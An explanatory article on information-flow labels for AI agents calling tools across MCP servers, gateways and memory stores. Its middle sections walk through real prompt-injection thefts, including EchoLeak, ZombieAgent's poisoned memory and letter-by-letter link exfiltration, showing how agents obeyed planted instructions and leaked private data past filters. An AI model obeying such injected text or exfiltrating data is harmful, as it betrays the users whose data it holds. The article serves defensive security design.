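# Keeping information-flow tracking intact when AI agents call tools across many processes and services

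## How AI agents leak data, and how information-flow tracking stops it

Information-flow control (IFC) is a family of computer-security techniques for controlling where data goes after a program has access to it. An IFC system attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels whenever a program combines the data, and checks the resulting label before the program takes any consequential action. Researchers developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s to protect military files and data on shared computers. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, which read text from strangers, handle private files and send messages, often within a single task. An agent's tools usually run in separate processes and on other companies' servers, so a check in one process can't use a label recorded only in another.

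### Agents, tools and servers

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, called the agent loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading mail, searching files and posting messages. The model returns either a reply for the user or a structured request for a tool call, containing the tool's name and arguments. The program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

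The model only outputs text requesting an email, and ordinary code decides whether to send it. Before the code acts, a component called a guard can read the labels and allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person.

A tool call is a source if it brings data in, and a sink if it can send data out or cause some other consequential effect. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) lists web search, reading email and retrieving stored memories as sources, and sending email, running code and posting to a web address as sinks. Some calls are both. Fetching a web page brings in the page but also sends the server's owner the requested address, including anything the agent wrote into it.

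Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent and keeps the conversation. A server offers tools, and may be a process on the same machine or a remote service. The host creates one client for each server, which talks only to that server. Operators sometimes add a gateway, a service that relays tool calls to the servers.

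Two features of this design matter for tracking. The protocol deliberately prevents servers from reading the whole conversation or looking into one another, and only the host keeps the full history. The July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as the largest since launch, also removed sessions from the protocol, so any running copy of a server can handle any request. A server that needs to keep information between calls must now issue an identifier and have the model pass it back as an argument. A mail server therefore has no information about the file the agent just opened unless someone builds a way to supply it.

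### From planted instructions to stolen data

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term some years before writing *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by analogy with SQL injection, where text typed into a form runs as a database command. Prompt injection works because the user's request, the web page and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

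An injection can lead to exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it, only if the agent has access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". Even loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can serve as the external channel. MCP makes it easy to combine all three by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers, and no supplier controls which tools are combined. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft against products from Microsoft, GitHub and many others.

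Filters that scan for malicious text catch some of these attacks. Willison sharply criticizes products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which is unacceptable in web security. Asking a person to approve each action also has problems. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve roughly 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as prompts accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it.

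IFC does this by checking what information went into a message, not how the message reads. A filter on outgoing text has to recognise the secret in the text. A tracker uses the list of records the agent has read, so it also catches paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out. The check runs in code outside the model, so it still applies when the trick has completely fooled the model.

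### Labels and the rule for combining them

A label has two parts, confidentiality and integrity. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes confidentiality as "who may observe this data?" and integrity as "what sources influenced this data?" The simplest integrity scale has two values, trusted and untrusted. Confidentiality can also have two, public and secret, but a set of permitted readers is more useful in an office, where almost all data can be read by someone. Taint marks data, or an agent's whole context, as influenced by an untrusted or private source.

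The rule for combining labels comes from Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model has a set of security classes, a relation that defines which classes information may flow between and in which direction, and an operator that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. She argued that these must form a lattice. In a lattice, the classes are partially ordered, and any two have a least upper bound, or join, which is the least restrictive class that information from both may flow into.

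She argues that a result must be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. If a system let a program store *a* + *b* in *c* but forbade copying *a* into *c*, anyone could defeat the ban by setting *b* to zero. The result needs no further restriction, since any place that may receive both inputs separately may as well receive what someone computes from them.

Write A ⊑ B when data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊔ B for the join. Then trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable and the reverse does not hold, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. For sets of readers the join is the intersection:

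{Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ana, Cho} = {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Cho} = {Ana}

Suppose only Ana and Ben may read a contract, and only Ana and Cho may read a salary list. A summary of both may go only to Ana, because it would reveal the salaries to Ben and the contract to Cho. This label is the set of people allowed to read the data, so a smaller set is a stricter label, and "public" is the set of everybody. A full label pairs this set with a trust level, as in (untrusted, {Ana}), and each part has its own rule for combining.

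An agent can leak data even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes Alex, whose agent is answering a backlog of email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its replies can go only to people allowed to read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the guard stops it from answering Marco without supervision. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

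The guard needs a policy as well as labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that Costa and colleagues had proposed. Under "trusted action", a call may proceed if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context. Under "permitted flow", data may leave if every recipient is allowed to read it. For tools that send data out, a call need satisfy only one of the rules, because people sometimes want to share a private document with someone new. Sharing it this way is declassification, a deliberate, authorised loosening of a label, and the policy allows it only where no untrusted text could have prompted it.

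The stricter ideal behind these rules is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. The formal test is to delete the first group's commands from the history and check whether the second group's outputs change. If they stay the same, nothing has leaked.

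Agents cannot realistically meet that standard. An assistant might read a contract and then book a meeting room only if the contract needs renegotiating. Anyone who can see the room calendar then learns something about the contract, even though the assistant copied none of its text into the booking. Denning called this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues think that preventing such flows would effectively mean banning publicly visible calls after any secret read, so their system enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It blocks direct movement of the data but doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

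### Why the whole context usually carries one label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each variable separately. A language model takes in its entire context at once, and any word of the output may depend on any word of the input. Nobody yet has a dependable general method for tracing which parts of the input affected the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, one can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its context.

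An agent's context label combines the labels of everything it has read so far in a task. *SPA* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the guard checks each tool call against the context label and the labels of the call's arguments. Denning's 1976 model already allowed for this, with processes whose class depends on what they have had access to.

Joining can only tighten a label, so the context label gets stricter as the task goes on. In a discussion of agent memory, *AgentKernel* (2026) calls a single worst-case label per session sound but "unusable", since one excerpt from an untrusted web page taints everything after it. That seems too harsh in general. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with injected attacks, Kolluri and colleagues found that even a basic IFC mechanism cut the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, without reducing the number of tasks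 completed. The baseline was an agent that needs approval for every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. Over-tainting is still a real problem, and designers reduce it by keeping some content out of the context altogether.

### Ana's assistant, run twice

Ana asks her assistant to deal with the morning's mail. One message, from an outsider, contains a buried instruction to send back the latest contract, which only Ana and Ben may read. The assistant can read mail, open files and send mail, so it has all three parts of the trifecta.

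In the first run, all three tools and the guard share one process. The outsider's email counts as public because the outsider wrote it and Ana's firm does not restrict such mail.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Read the outsider's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Open the contract | trusted, {Ana, Ben} | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |
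| Request an email to the outsider | none | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |

At the last step, the guard checks both rules. "Trusted action" fails because the context is untrusted, and "permitted flow" fails because the outsider is not in {Ana, Ben}, so the guard blocks the send. It would also block the send if the assistant had translated the contract into Finnish. It would allow an email to Ben.

The second run moves one component. The assistant still reads mail and opens files on Ana's laptop, where a process records the labels as before, but outgoing mail now passes through the firm's gateway. The gateway has its own guard, the same policy and its own store of records. When the send request arrives, the gateway's guard computes the context label from its records for this task, but it has none because the two reads never went through the gateway.

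By Denning's definitions, the join of no labels is the lowest class in the lattice, which for Ana's assistant is (trusted, public). Both rules therefore pass, and the contract goes out. The policy was right and the guard applied it correctly, but the guard could not distinguish an agent that had read nothing from one whose reads were recorded elsewhere.

This is fragmented state, in which label records are spread over several components and none holds them all. It can occur without a gateway. Kim and colleagues found it on a single machine, where a shell command can read a file without the contents entering the agent's context, so the context label does not reflect the read. Their system keeps a separate label for the shell and returns it with the command's output.

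*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a similar case in which one agent reads an untrusted instruction and passes it to another. When the message travelled through the tracking layer, the taint went with it and the layer blocked the second agent's critical call. The layer did not protect a side channel outside it. Signing the messages would not have helped, since a valid signature proves who sent a message but not what the sender had read.

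*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts a guard made up of several gateways and proxies, provided that together they check every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them. But many actions cannot be judged in isolation, and Ana's gateway could enforce rules but had no record of earlier observations. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping that record at the point of enforcement instead of in the agent's memory.

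The gateway failed open, meaning it allowed an action without the information needed to evaluate it. A gateway that fails closed refuses in that situation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes denying by default among its design principles, under the name "fail-safe defaults". That name is now confusing because NIST's glossary defines *fail safe* as a mode that prevents damage to specified resources, even though the failure "still might cause a security compromise", so "fail closed" is the clearer term. To fail closed, Ana's gateway would need to distinguish an agent that has read nothing restricted from an agent with no record of what it has read, and refuse in the second case.

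It also failed silently. The laptop's log contains two ordinary reads and the gateway's log contains one permitted email, so neither would give an administrator a reason to investigate. Refusing to send the email without explanation would have prevented the leak, but Ana would have seen only that her email wasn't sent, and might have blamed a network fault. Failing loudly means refusing and also reporting that tracking was lost, and where. Here, the report would say that the gateway had received no label records from Ana's laptop for this task.

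## What known prompt-injection thefts show about where tracking is needed

Ana's gateway is invented, but researchers have documented many real paths from planted text to stolen data. Five of them, published between May 2025 and July 2026, cross most of the boundaries where an agent system could lose a label. Researchers demonstrated all five on widely used products, and their reports describe no real victims.

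Most of these products had no label tracking, so a theft from them shows a path that a tracker would have to cover. A theft is evidence of fragmented state only if a guard was in place and lacked a record that another component held.

### One server, two repositories

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. Its official MCP server lets an agent work with every repository the user's access token covers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a theft that needs only this server.

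Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The attacker files one that contains instructions for the agent. When the owner asks the agent to look through the open issues, it reads the attacker's issue, opens the owner's private repositories and copies what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone can read it. In the researchers' test on demonstration repositories, the agent published details of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plans to move to South America.

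Invariant Labs used Claude Desktop, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. The model's safety training did not prevent the theft, and Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code. The owner's token permitted every call, but the calls caused harm when made in sequence.

The label has to depend on which repository a call names, not just on which tool it uses, because the same file-reading tool serves public and private repositories. Invariant Labs proposes a simpler rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would stop the theft, but it would also block any legitimate task that needs two repositories. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) reports blocking the same attack with SAMOS, a gateway that keeps a confidentiality label for each session.

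GitHub has since added defences. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain credentials such as access keys. GitHub acknowledges that this won't stop leaks of other data, so the salary would still have leaked. In December, GitHub (2025) began stripping invisible text from issues and pull requests by default and added an optional Lockdown mode, which hides public-repository content written by people without push access (permission to change the code).

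In lockdown mode, the server in effect gives text an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, based on its author's permissions. But it withholds the untrusted text instead of passing it on with a label, so a maintainer can't get help with strangers' bug reports, which was the task in the demonstration.

Lockdown mode also had a fault in its cache. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a copy of the server handling several users over HTTP kept one cache for the whole process, set it up with the first user's credentials, and then used those credentials for everyone else's lockdown checks. If Ana connected first, the check on what Ben's agent could read depended on Ana's access to GitHub. Version 1.1.2 fixed the fault. The advisory doesn't describe a theft, but the fault shows that moving scattered tracking records into one shared store is risky unless the store keeps each user's records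 apart.

A similar attack appeared in July 2026 against Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing code. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which the security company Manifold Security put instructions in a pull request's description that a coding agent reads but a browser doesn't display. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the agent works with the reviewer's permissions, so the attacker can use it to reach data in other projects. Ordinary access control doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer is allowed to read those projects.

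### From the server to the browser

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a setting in which Copilot could not send email by itself. The sink was the display of an answer, so a list of Copilot's tools would not have included an obvious way for data to leave.

The attack, found by the research team Aim Labs, begins when someone outside the company sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot's search step retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes private data. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams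 service, which fetches the attacker's address for the browser and so delivers the data.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists four protections that the attack passed one at a time:

| Protection | What it covered | How the attack passed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Text of the incoming email | The instructions read as if meant for the human recipient |
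| Link removal | Links in Copilot's answer | The answer used a link notation that the filter missed |
| Content security policy | Domains from which the page may load images | The approved list included the Teams service |
| Source mentions | Documents that Copilot names as its sources | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

Each protection covered one part of the path. The browser's check, for example, used only the image's domain. It could not detect that an outsider's email had shaped the answer or that the image's address contained text from internal files. If the context had been labeled (untrusted, {employee}), a guard could have refused any outside request triggered by the answer, however the link was written.

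Copilot's mentions of its sources come closest to a record of where data came from. The attacker disabled them by asking the model to leave them out. This was possible because the model wrote the mentions itself, so text in its context could change them.

Ravia also explains that the attacker made retrieval more likely by making the test email long, with sections on many common office topics, each repeating the instructions. Search systems of this kind often divide long documents into pieces and retrieve the pieces that match a question. A tracker would therefore need to put the sender's label on every piece, because a label stored only with the original email would be lost at the search index, before Copilot read any of the text.

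The Teams detour shows why a domain name is a poor substitute for a set of permitted readers. A service that fetches any address it is given can pass data to any site on the internet, even if Microsoft runs the service. Willison has collected other examples. Claude Cowork, an agent product from Anthropic, limited outgoing traffic to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own file-upload service, so an injected instruction could send the user's files to an attacker's account there. Salesforce's approved list contained an expired domain, which researchers registered.

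Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, a month before public disclosure, and confirmed that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft now strips the link notation and embedded images from incoming external mail, and reportedly offers options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These changes restrict the known attack route. The further defences Reddy and Gujral recommend include access control based on where content came from, which is closer to label tracking.

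The description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system seems too broad. Willison lists similar demonstrations against ChatGPT from April 2023 and Slack from August 2024. He also observes that vendors usually fix these problems by closing the specific channel used to send data out, which leaves the agent able to mix private data with a stranger's instructions and leak it once someone finds another channel.

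### From one agent to another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and divide a task among themselves. In 2025 the security company AppOmni used this feature to copy a restricted ticket to someone who wasn't allowed to read it.

The attacker in the test had a low-privilege account that could create tickets but not read other people's. They put instructions in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then asked a categorising agent, whose job is to read and summarise tickets, to process it. The categorising agent couldn't carry out the planted instructions, so the platform found a record-management agent that could. That agent read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.

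Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the user who starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. The access rules had correctly stopped the attacker from opening the restricted ticket, but the administrator was allowed to read it and to update the attacker's own ticket.

The stolen text never left the company's ServiceNow system, so a guard that checks only outgoing email and web requests would have missed it. Writing to a shared record is therefore a sink whenever someone else can read the record. AppOmni also managed to send records out by email where the system allowed it.

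The handoff between agents also exposes a weakness in the policy that Kolluri and colleagues use, which allows a send that satisfies either of two rules. Suppose each agent had its own tracker. The record-management agent opened the restricted ticket itself, so its tracker would have the right list of readers. But if the categorising agent's request arrived without its taint, the record-management agent's context would appear trusted. The copy would then satisfy the "trusted action" rule, and the guard would allow it even though the confidentiality label was accurate.

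The same thing happens if the taint survives but the list of readers is lost. The data then appears public, so the "permitted flow" check passes. Under an either-or policy, only one check has to pass, so losing either part of a label can be as bad as losing both.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. By default, the platform groups agents deployed to the same channel into one team and lets them discover one another. AppOmni advises customers to separate agents by task and to require human supervision for tools that change records or send email. It also recommends its own monitoring product. Invariant Labs, Aim Labs and Radware have similar commercial interests, so their accounts of the attacks deserve more weight than their claims about remedies. ServiceNow's confirmation makes this attack path hard to dispute.

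### From one chat to the next

ChatGPT's Memory feature stores information about the user for later chats. Connectors link ChatGPT to outside services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that uses Memory to keep control of the assistant after the original chat ends.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this. ChatGPT could not use Memory in a chat that had already used Connectors, so instructions in an email could not reach the memory store. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's links if they came from Memory.

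Radware found an attack that broke neither rule. The user shares a file with ChatGPT, perhaps one received from a stranger, and instructions in the file cause ChatGPT to save new entries in Memory. One entry is an instruction to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and another is an instruction to save any sensitive information the user mentions. In a later chat, ChatGPT reads Memory before using the Gmail connector, an order that the Connectors rule allowed. The links that carry the data out are in the email, so the ban on links from Memory didn't apply.

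The instruction thus moves from a file to a chat, then to the memory store, and then to every new chat. If the memory entry had kept an untrusted label, each new chat that loaded it would have started with an untrusted context. Instead, ChatGPT treated the entry like a preference the user had expressed. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. That harm can occur without any data leaving, so a guard that checks only confidentiality would miss it.

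Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and the company handling OpenAI's bug reports reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

### Secrets in the choice of links

ZombieAgent also bypassed a restriction on which links ChatGPT could open. In earlier attacks, the agent added private data to the end of an attacker's web address and opened it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as supplied. Radware then supplied a separate link for each letter and digit and one for a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening them in the right order.

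The agent leaks private information through its choice of link, though no individual link contains any. There are 37 possible links, one for each of 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, so each request can reveal up to log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits, and a nine-character name takes nine requests.

In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used much the same method against Claude. Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had entered, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose pages were linked letter by letter, with instructions to find the user's profile by following the links. Claude had memories of the user's past chats, and the links it followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the instructions only to Claude's fetching tool, so a person checking the page would not have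 seen them.

When Anthropic released the tool for developers in September 2025, it listed links from fetched pages among the permitted addresses, so the guard was following its documented policy. The guard had the record it needed of where each address came from, but the policy accepted a source that an attacker could control. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. It said it had already found the problem internally and did not pay Paul a bounty.

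OpenAI now uses a different test. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT may automatically load an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. For any other address, the system warns the user or tells the agent to try another site. OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and also applies it to searches in its Deep Research tool.

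This is a good defence against addresses built from private data, because a crawler is unlikely to have seen them. It may be weaker when the agent chooses among links an attacker has prepared. If the attacker got all 37 pages into the public index, each address would pass the check, and the order in which the agent opened them could still spell out a secret. OpenAI's stated guarantee covers only data that leaks "through the URL itself".

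A label guard can make the same mistake. Each prepared link comes word for word from the attacker, so its label is (untrusted, public), and a guard that checks only this label would let it through. But once the agent has read the user's mail or memories, the context label is (untrusted, {user}), and the website's owner is not in {user}. The request then fails both of Kolluri and colleagues' rules, regardless of what the address contains.

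The drawback is over-tainting. After an assistant reads one private email and one untrusted page, it would need approval even to check the weather. A vendor can reasonably prefer a narrower rule about links, but that leaves some of these channels open.

### Tools and clicks as untrusted sources

None of the tools in the five thefts was malicious. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) studies what happens if one of an agent's tools is malicious, a threat it calls cross-tool harvesting and polluting.

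An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions. Li and colleagues write the choice at step *i* as

*Tᵢ* = select(*Sᵢ*, *D*)

where *Tᵢ* is the set of tools chosen, *Sᵢ* is the agent's current context and *D* is the set of all tool descriptions. The author of a tool writes part of *D*, and so can influence when the agent will use it. One of their examples targets a YouTube search tool that needs its input as a comma-separated list. The malicious tool's description offers to prepare such lists, so the agent calls it just before each search and hands over the query. The tool can record the query, ask for other data from the task or return a different query that brings up misleading videos.

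The researchers built a program called Chord that generates malicious companions for existing tools and tests them with working agents. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular kits for building agents. Chord could insert a malicious tool into the work of at least 75% of them. Among those, it could harvest data in 72% of cases and pollute results in 68%, or roughly half of the 66 tools in each case. Several existing protections failed to stop the attacks. These figures measure how easily an attack works once a malicious tool is installed, not how many malicious tools are in circulation.

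Every argument passed to an outside tool can therefore be a leak, even if the tool is described as only tidying up text. The guard needs to treat the tool's operator as a recipient. Tool descriptions also need their own labels, because they enter the context before the agent has called anything, and an attacker's server can change them after a developer has reviewed them. If a tracker labels only the results of tool calls, a task could start with an attacker's text in a context marked as trusted.

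A request that appears to come from the user may be forged. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a July 2026 finding by Manifold Security about Claude for Chrome, an assistant that runs as a browser extension. A click starts one of nine built-in tasks, but the extension did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. A system that automatically labels user requests as trusted would have labeled the forged request as trusted too.

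### How much of this is evidence of fragmentation

Four of the five thefts show only which paths tracking must cover. The published accounts describe no label guard in GitHub's server, Copilot or Now Assist. EchoLeak does not count as fragmentation because, although its four protections shared very little, none of them kept labels that another could have used. Claude's web-fetching tool did have a guard based on origin, and its record was complete, but its policy allowed too much.

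ZombieAgent is the only case that looks like fragmentation. OpenAI's rules depended on what had happened in the current chat and had no information that a file in an earlier chat had produced the memory entry. Radware describes how the rules behaved but not how OpenAI built them, so even this case is uncertain. If no part of ChatGPT recorded the link between the file and the memory entry, the label was missing from the start, so this would not be fragmentation.

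Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Browsers normally prevent this with the same-origin policy, which depends on a record of where each page came from. An agent that reads several sites puts their text into one context, where that record no longer controls what happens to it. This looks very much like fragmented state, but the finding concerns reading across sites, so it doesn't count as a sixth complete theft.

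One uncertain case is weak evidence that fragmentation causes thefts in practice. But so few products keep labels that we would expect few thefts in which labels were lost. The paths the thefts took are a stronger reason to worry about fragmentation. Four of the five thefts cross at least one boundary between a store, an agent or a browser and the rest of the system, and the GitHub theft would too if its reads and writes went through separate gateways.

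Under Kolluri and colleagues' two rules, a guard would have stopped each theft only if both halves of the label had reached the sink:

| Theft | Label needed | Sink where the guard needs it | Boundary the label had to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Untrusted, from the issue; owner only, from the private repository | Opening a public pull request | From one tool call to the next, through the host |
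| EchoLeak | Untrusted, from the outside email; permitted employees only, from internal files | Displaying an answer that loads an outside image | From the search index to the model, then from the server to the browser |
| ServiceNow | Untrusted, from the attacker's ticket; permitted staff only, from the restricted ticket | Updating a ticket that the attacker can read | From the categorising agent to the record-management agent |
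| ZombieAgent | Untrusted, from the shared file and the email; user only, from mail and chats | Opening a web link | From one chat to the next, through Memory |
| Claude web fetching | Untrusted, from the web page; user only, from memories of past chats | Fetching each further link | From the memory store to the chat, then from one fetch to the next |

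## Finding every place where tracking state can split

Researchers had already traced the boundaries that the five thefts crossed, but an operator has to find the boundaries in a system nobody has attacked yet. A reliable way is to list the label records, then check for each movement of data whether the receiving component can also find the data's label.

### Mapping a deployment

The inventory starts with every component that reads, relays, stores or sends data for the agent. A list of the agent's tools is too short for this purpose, because EchoLeak sent data out by displaying an answer and ZombieAgent hid in a memory store. For each component, the operator notes where its label record lives, what key finds the record, how long it lasts and what happens to it on a restart. A fuller version of Ana's system might look like this:

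| Component | Role | Where its labels live | Key | Lifetime | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant on Ana's laptop | Reads, relays | Process memory | Conversation ID | Until the program closes | Chat text reloads, labels don't |
| Shell on the laptop | Reads, sends | Nowhere | None | None | Files survive without labels |
| Gateway, four copies | Relays, sends | Each copy's own memory | MCP session ID | 30 idle minutes | Empty |
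| Document cache | Stores | Nowhere | None | None | Depends on the cache |
| Notes store | Stores | Nowhere | None | None | Notes survive without labels |
| Overnight report job | Reads, sends | Its own memory | Job ID | Until the job ends | Empty |

The operator then follows each route from a source to a sink. At every crossing, the next component must be able to reach the label record and look it up under the right key before the record disappears. The laptop stores the contract's label under a conversation ID, but the gateway looks for labels under a session ID, so the gateway would not find the label even if both used the same database.

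The restart column reveals faults that don't appear in normal running. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) notes that most clients save their chats. If the laptop saves the text but keeps the labels only in memory, reopening yesterday's conversation puts the contract back into the context with an empty label, so the tracking state splits even though the data hasn't left the laptop.

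### Four copies of one guard

Operators often run several copies of a busy service behind a load balancer, which assigns each request to one of them. Suppose Ana's gateway has four copies, each with its own memory, and the balancer independently picks a random copy for each call.

The agent makes one untrusted read and later asks to send an email. Whichever copy judges the email, the probability that the same copy handled the read is 1/4. After *k* untrusted reads, the probability that it handled at least one is

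1 − (3/4)ᵏ

For three reads this is 1 − 27/64 = 37/64, or about 58%.

The actual protection is weaker, because under Kolluri and colleagues' either-or policy the guard blocks a send only if it finds both an untrusted mark and a private mark. With one read of each kind, the probability that the judging copy has both marks is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the contract leaks in 15 runs out of 16. Even with three reads of each kind, the guard blocks only (37/64)², or about a third, of the sends.

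Retries make this worse. With one read of each kind, at most one copy has both marks. If the email reaches that copy and the guard refuses it, a retry has a 3/4 chance of reaching a different copy, which will allow it. The guard blocks both attempts in only 1/64 of runs.

These figures assume that each call is routed independently. The Model Context Protocol announcement of the July 2026 revision describes a "round-robin" balancer, which gives requests to the copies in turn. With no other traffic, Ana's three calls (read the email, open the contract, send) go to three different copies, and the guard never blocks the theft. Heavy traffic from other users would make the routing closer to random. Sticky routing, which sends all of one client's calls to the same copy, avoids the problem until that copy restarts or the balancer moves the client. A test with a single copy passes every time, so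 the fault may appear only after the operator adds more copies.

A guard that starts afresh for every call has no earlier reads in memory. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) shows how an ordinary upgrade can cause this. The old server kept one server object in memory for each session. The new version creates a new one for each request, so a guard that stored its labels in that object would lose them between calls.

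### Work outside the guard's view

Kim and colleagues found that shell commands can move data without passing it through the agent's context. Commands can also start programs that keep running, or leave files for a later command to read. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) gives rules for tracking such flows inside an operating system. Under these rules, taint spreads from a process to the processes it starts, signals or exchanges messages with, and to the files it creates or modifies. An operator can use the rules as a checklist for an agent's shell. A single label for the whole shell covers most of the list, but if two shells share a folder, the folder needs a label too.

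A main agent can give parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate agents with their own contexts. *Ghost in the Agent* observes that sub-agents and external memory break up the execution trace, which makes taint hard to maintain across separate calls. A sub-agent should start with the main agent's context label, because the main agent wrote the instructions after reading everything in its context. When the sub-agent returns its answer, its label should be merged into the main agent's.

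Sub-agents can also pass data to one another without going through the main agent. Alexander describes several shopping agents that share one basket but each use their own browser. If the basket accepts notes, an agent that has read a malicious page could copy the page's instructions into a note, and the other agents would read them with no sign of where they came from.

Background tasks separate a request from its result. Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can answer a tool call with a task ID and let the client ask for the result later. In Google's example, a shared data store holds a refund's status while the work continues. The store must also hold the request's label, or whoever collects the result will receive it without one. The task may also read more data after the guard approves its start, so the label it had at approval can be out of date by the time it sends anything.

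### Labels that disappear before the data

A cache can put data into the context without a call the guard can record. The Model Context Protocol changelog requires servers to specify how long clients may reuse results such as tool lists and the contents of resources (documents a server offers for reading), and whether shared intermediaries may store them. If Ana's assistant gets a document from a cache on the laptop, a guard at the gateway has no record of the read. Alexander wants sub-agents to inherit cached tool lists instead of fetching them again, so the sub-agents should also inherit the labels on the tool descriptions.

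A similar problem can arise when a long conversation fills the context and the host replaces older messages with a summary. If the host then recomputes the context label from only the remaining messages, it drops the contract's label, even though the summary may still contain the contract's contents. The summary should carry the full context label as it was when the model wrote the summary.

Records can also expire during a task. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, describes a workflow that waits an hour for human approval and then resumes. Ana's gateway drops its labels after 30 idle minutes, so it would treat the resumed workflow as if the agent had read nothing.

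A system can lose labels by design. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, erases its labels at the end of each run. That works if the data disappears too, but anything the agent has saved to memory outlives its label. *MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry instead.

### Why MCP removed sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP client using HTTP opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session ID. The client then sent that ID with every request in the Mcp-Session-Id header. This made the session ID a convenient key for any state a server or gateway kept between requests, including taint.

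The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake, the session and the header. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. Instead of a session, the server now issues an identifier called a handle, such as a basket number, for the model to pass back. MCP has no special type for handles and treats them like any other text.

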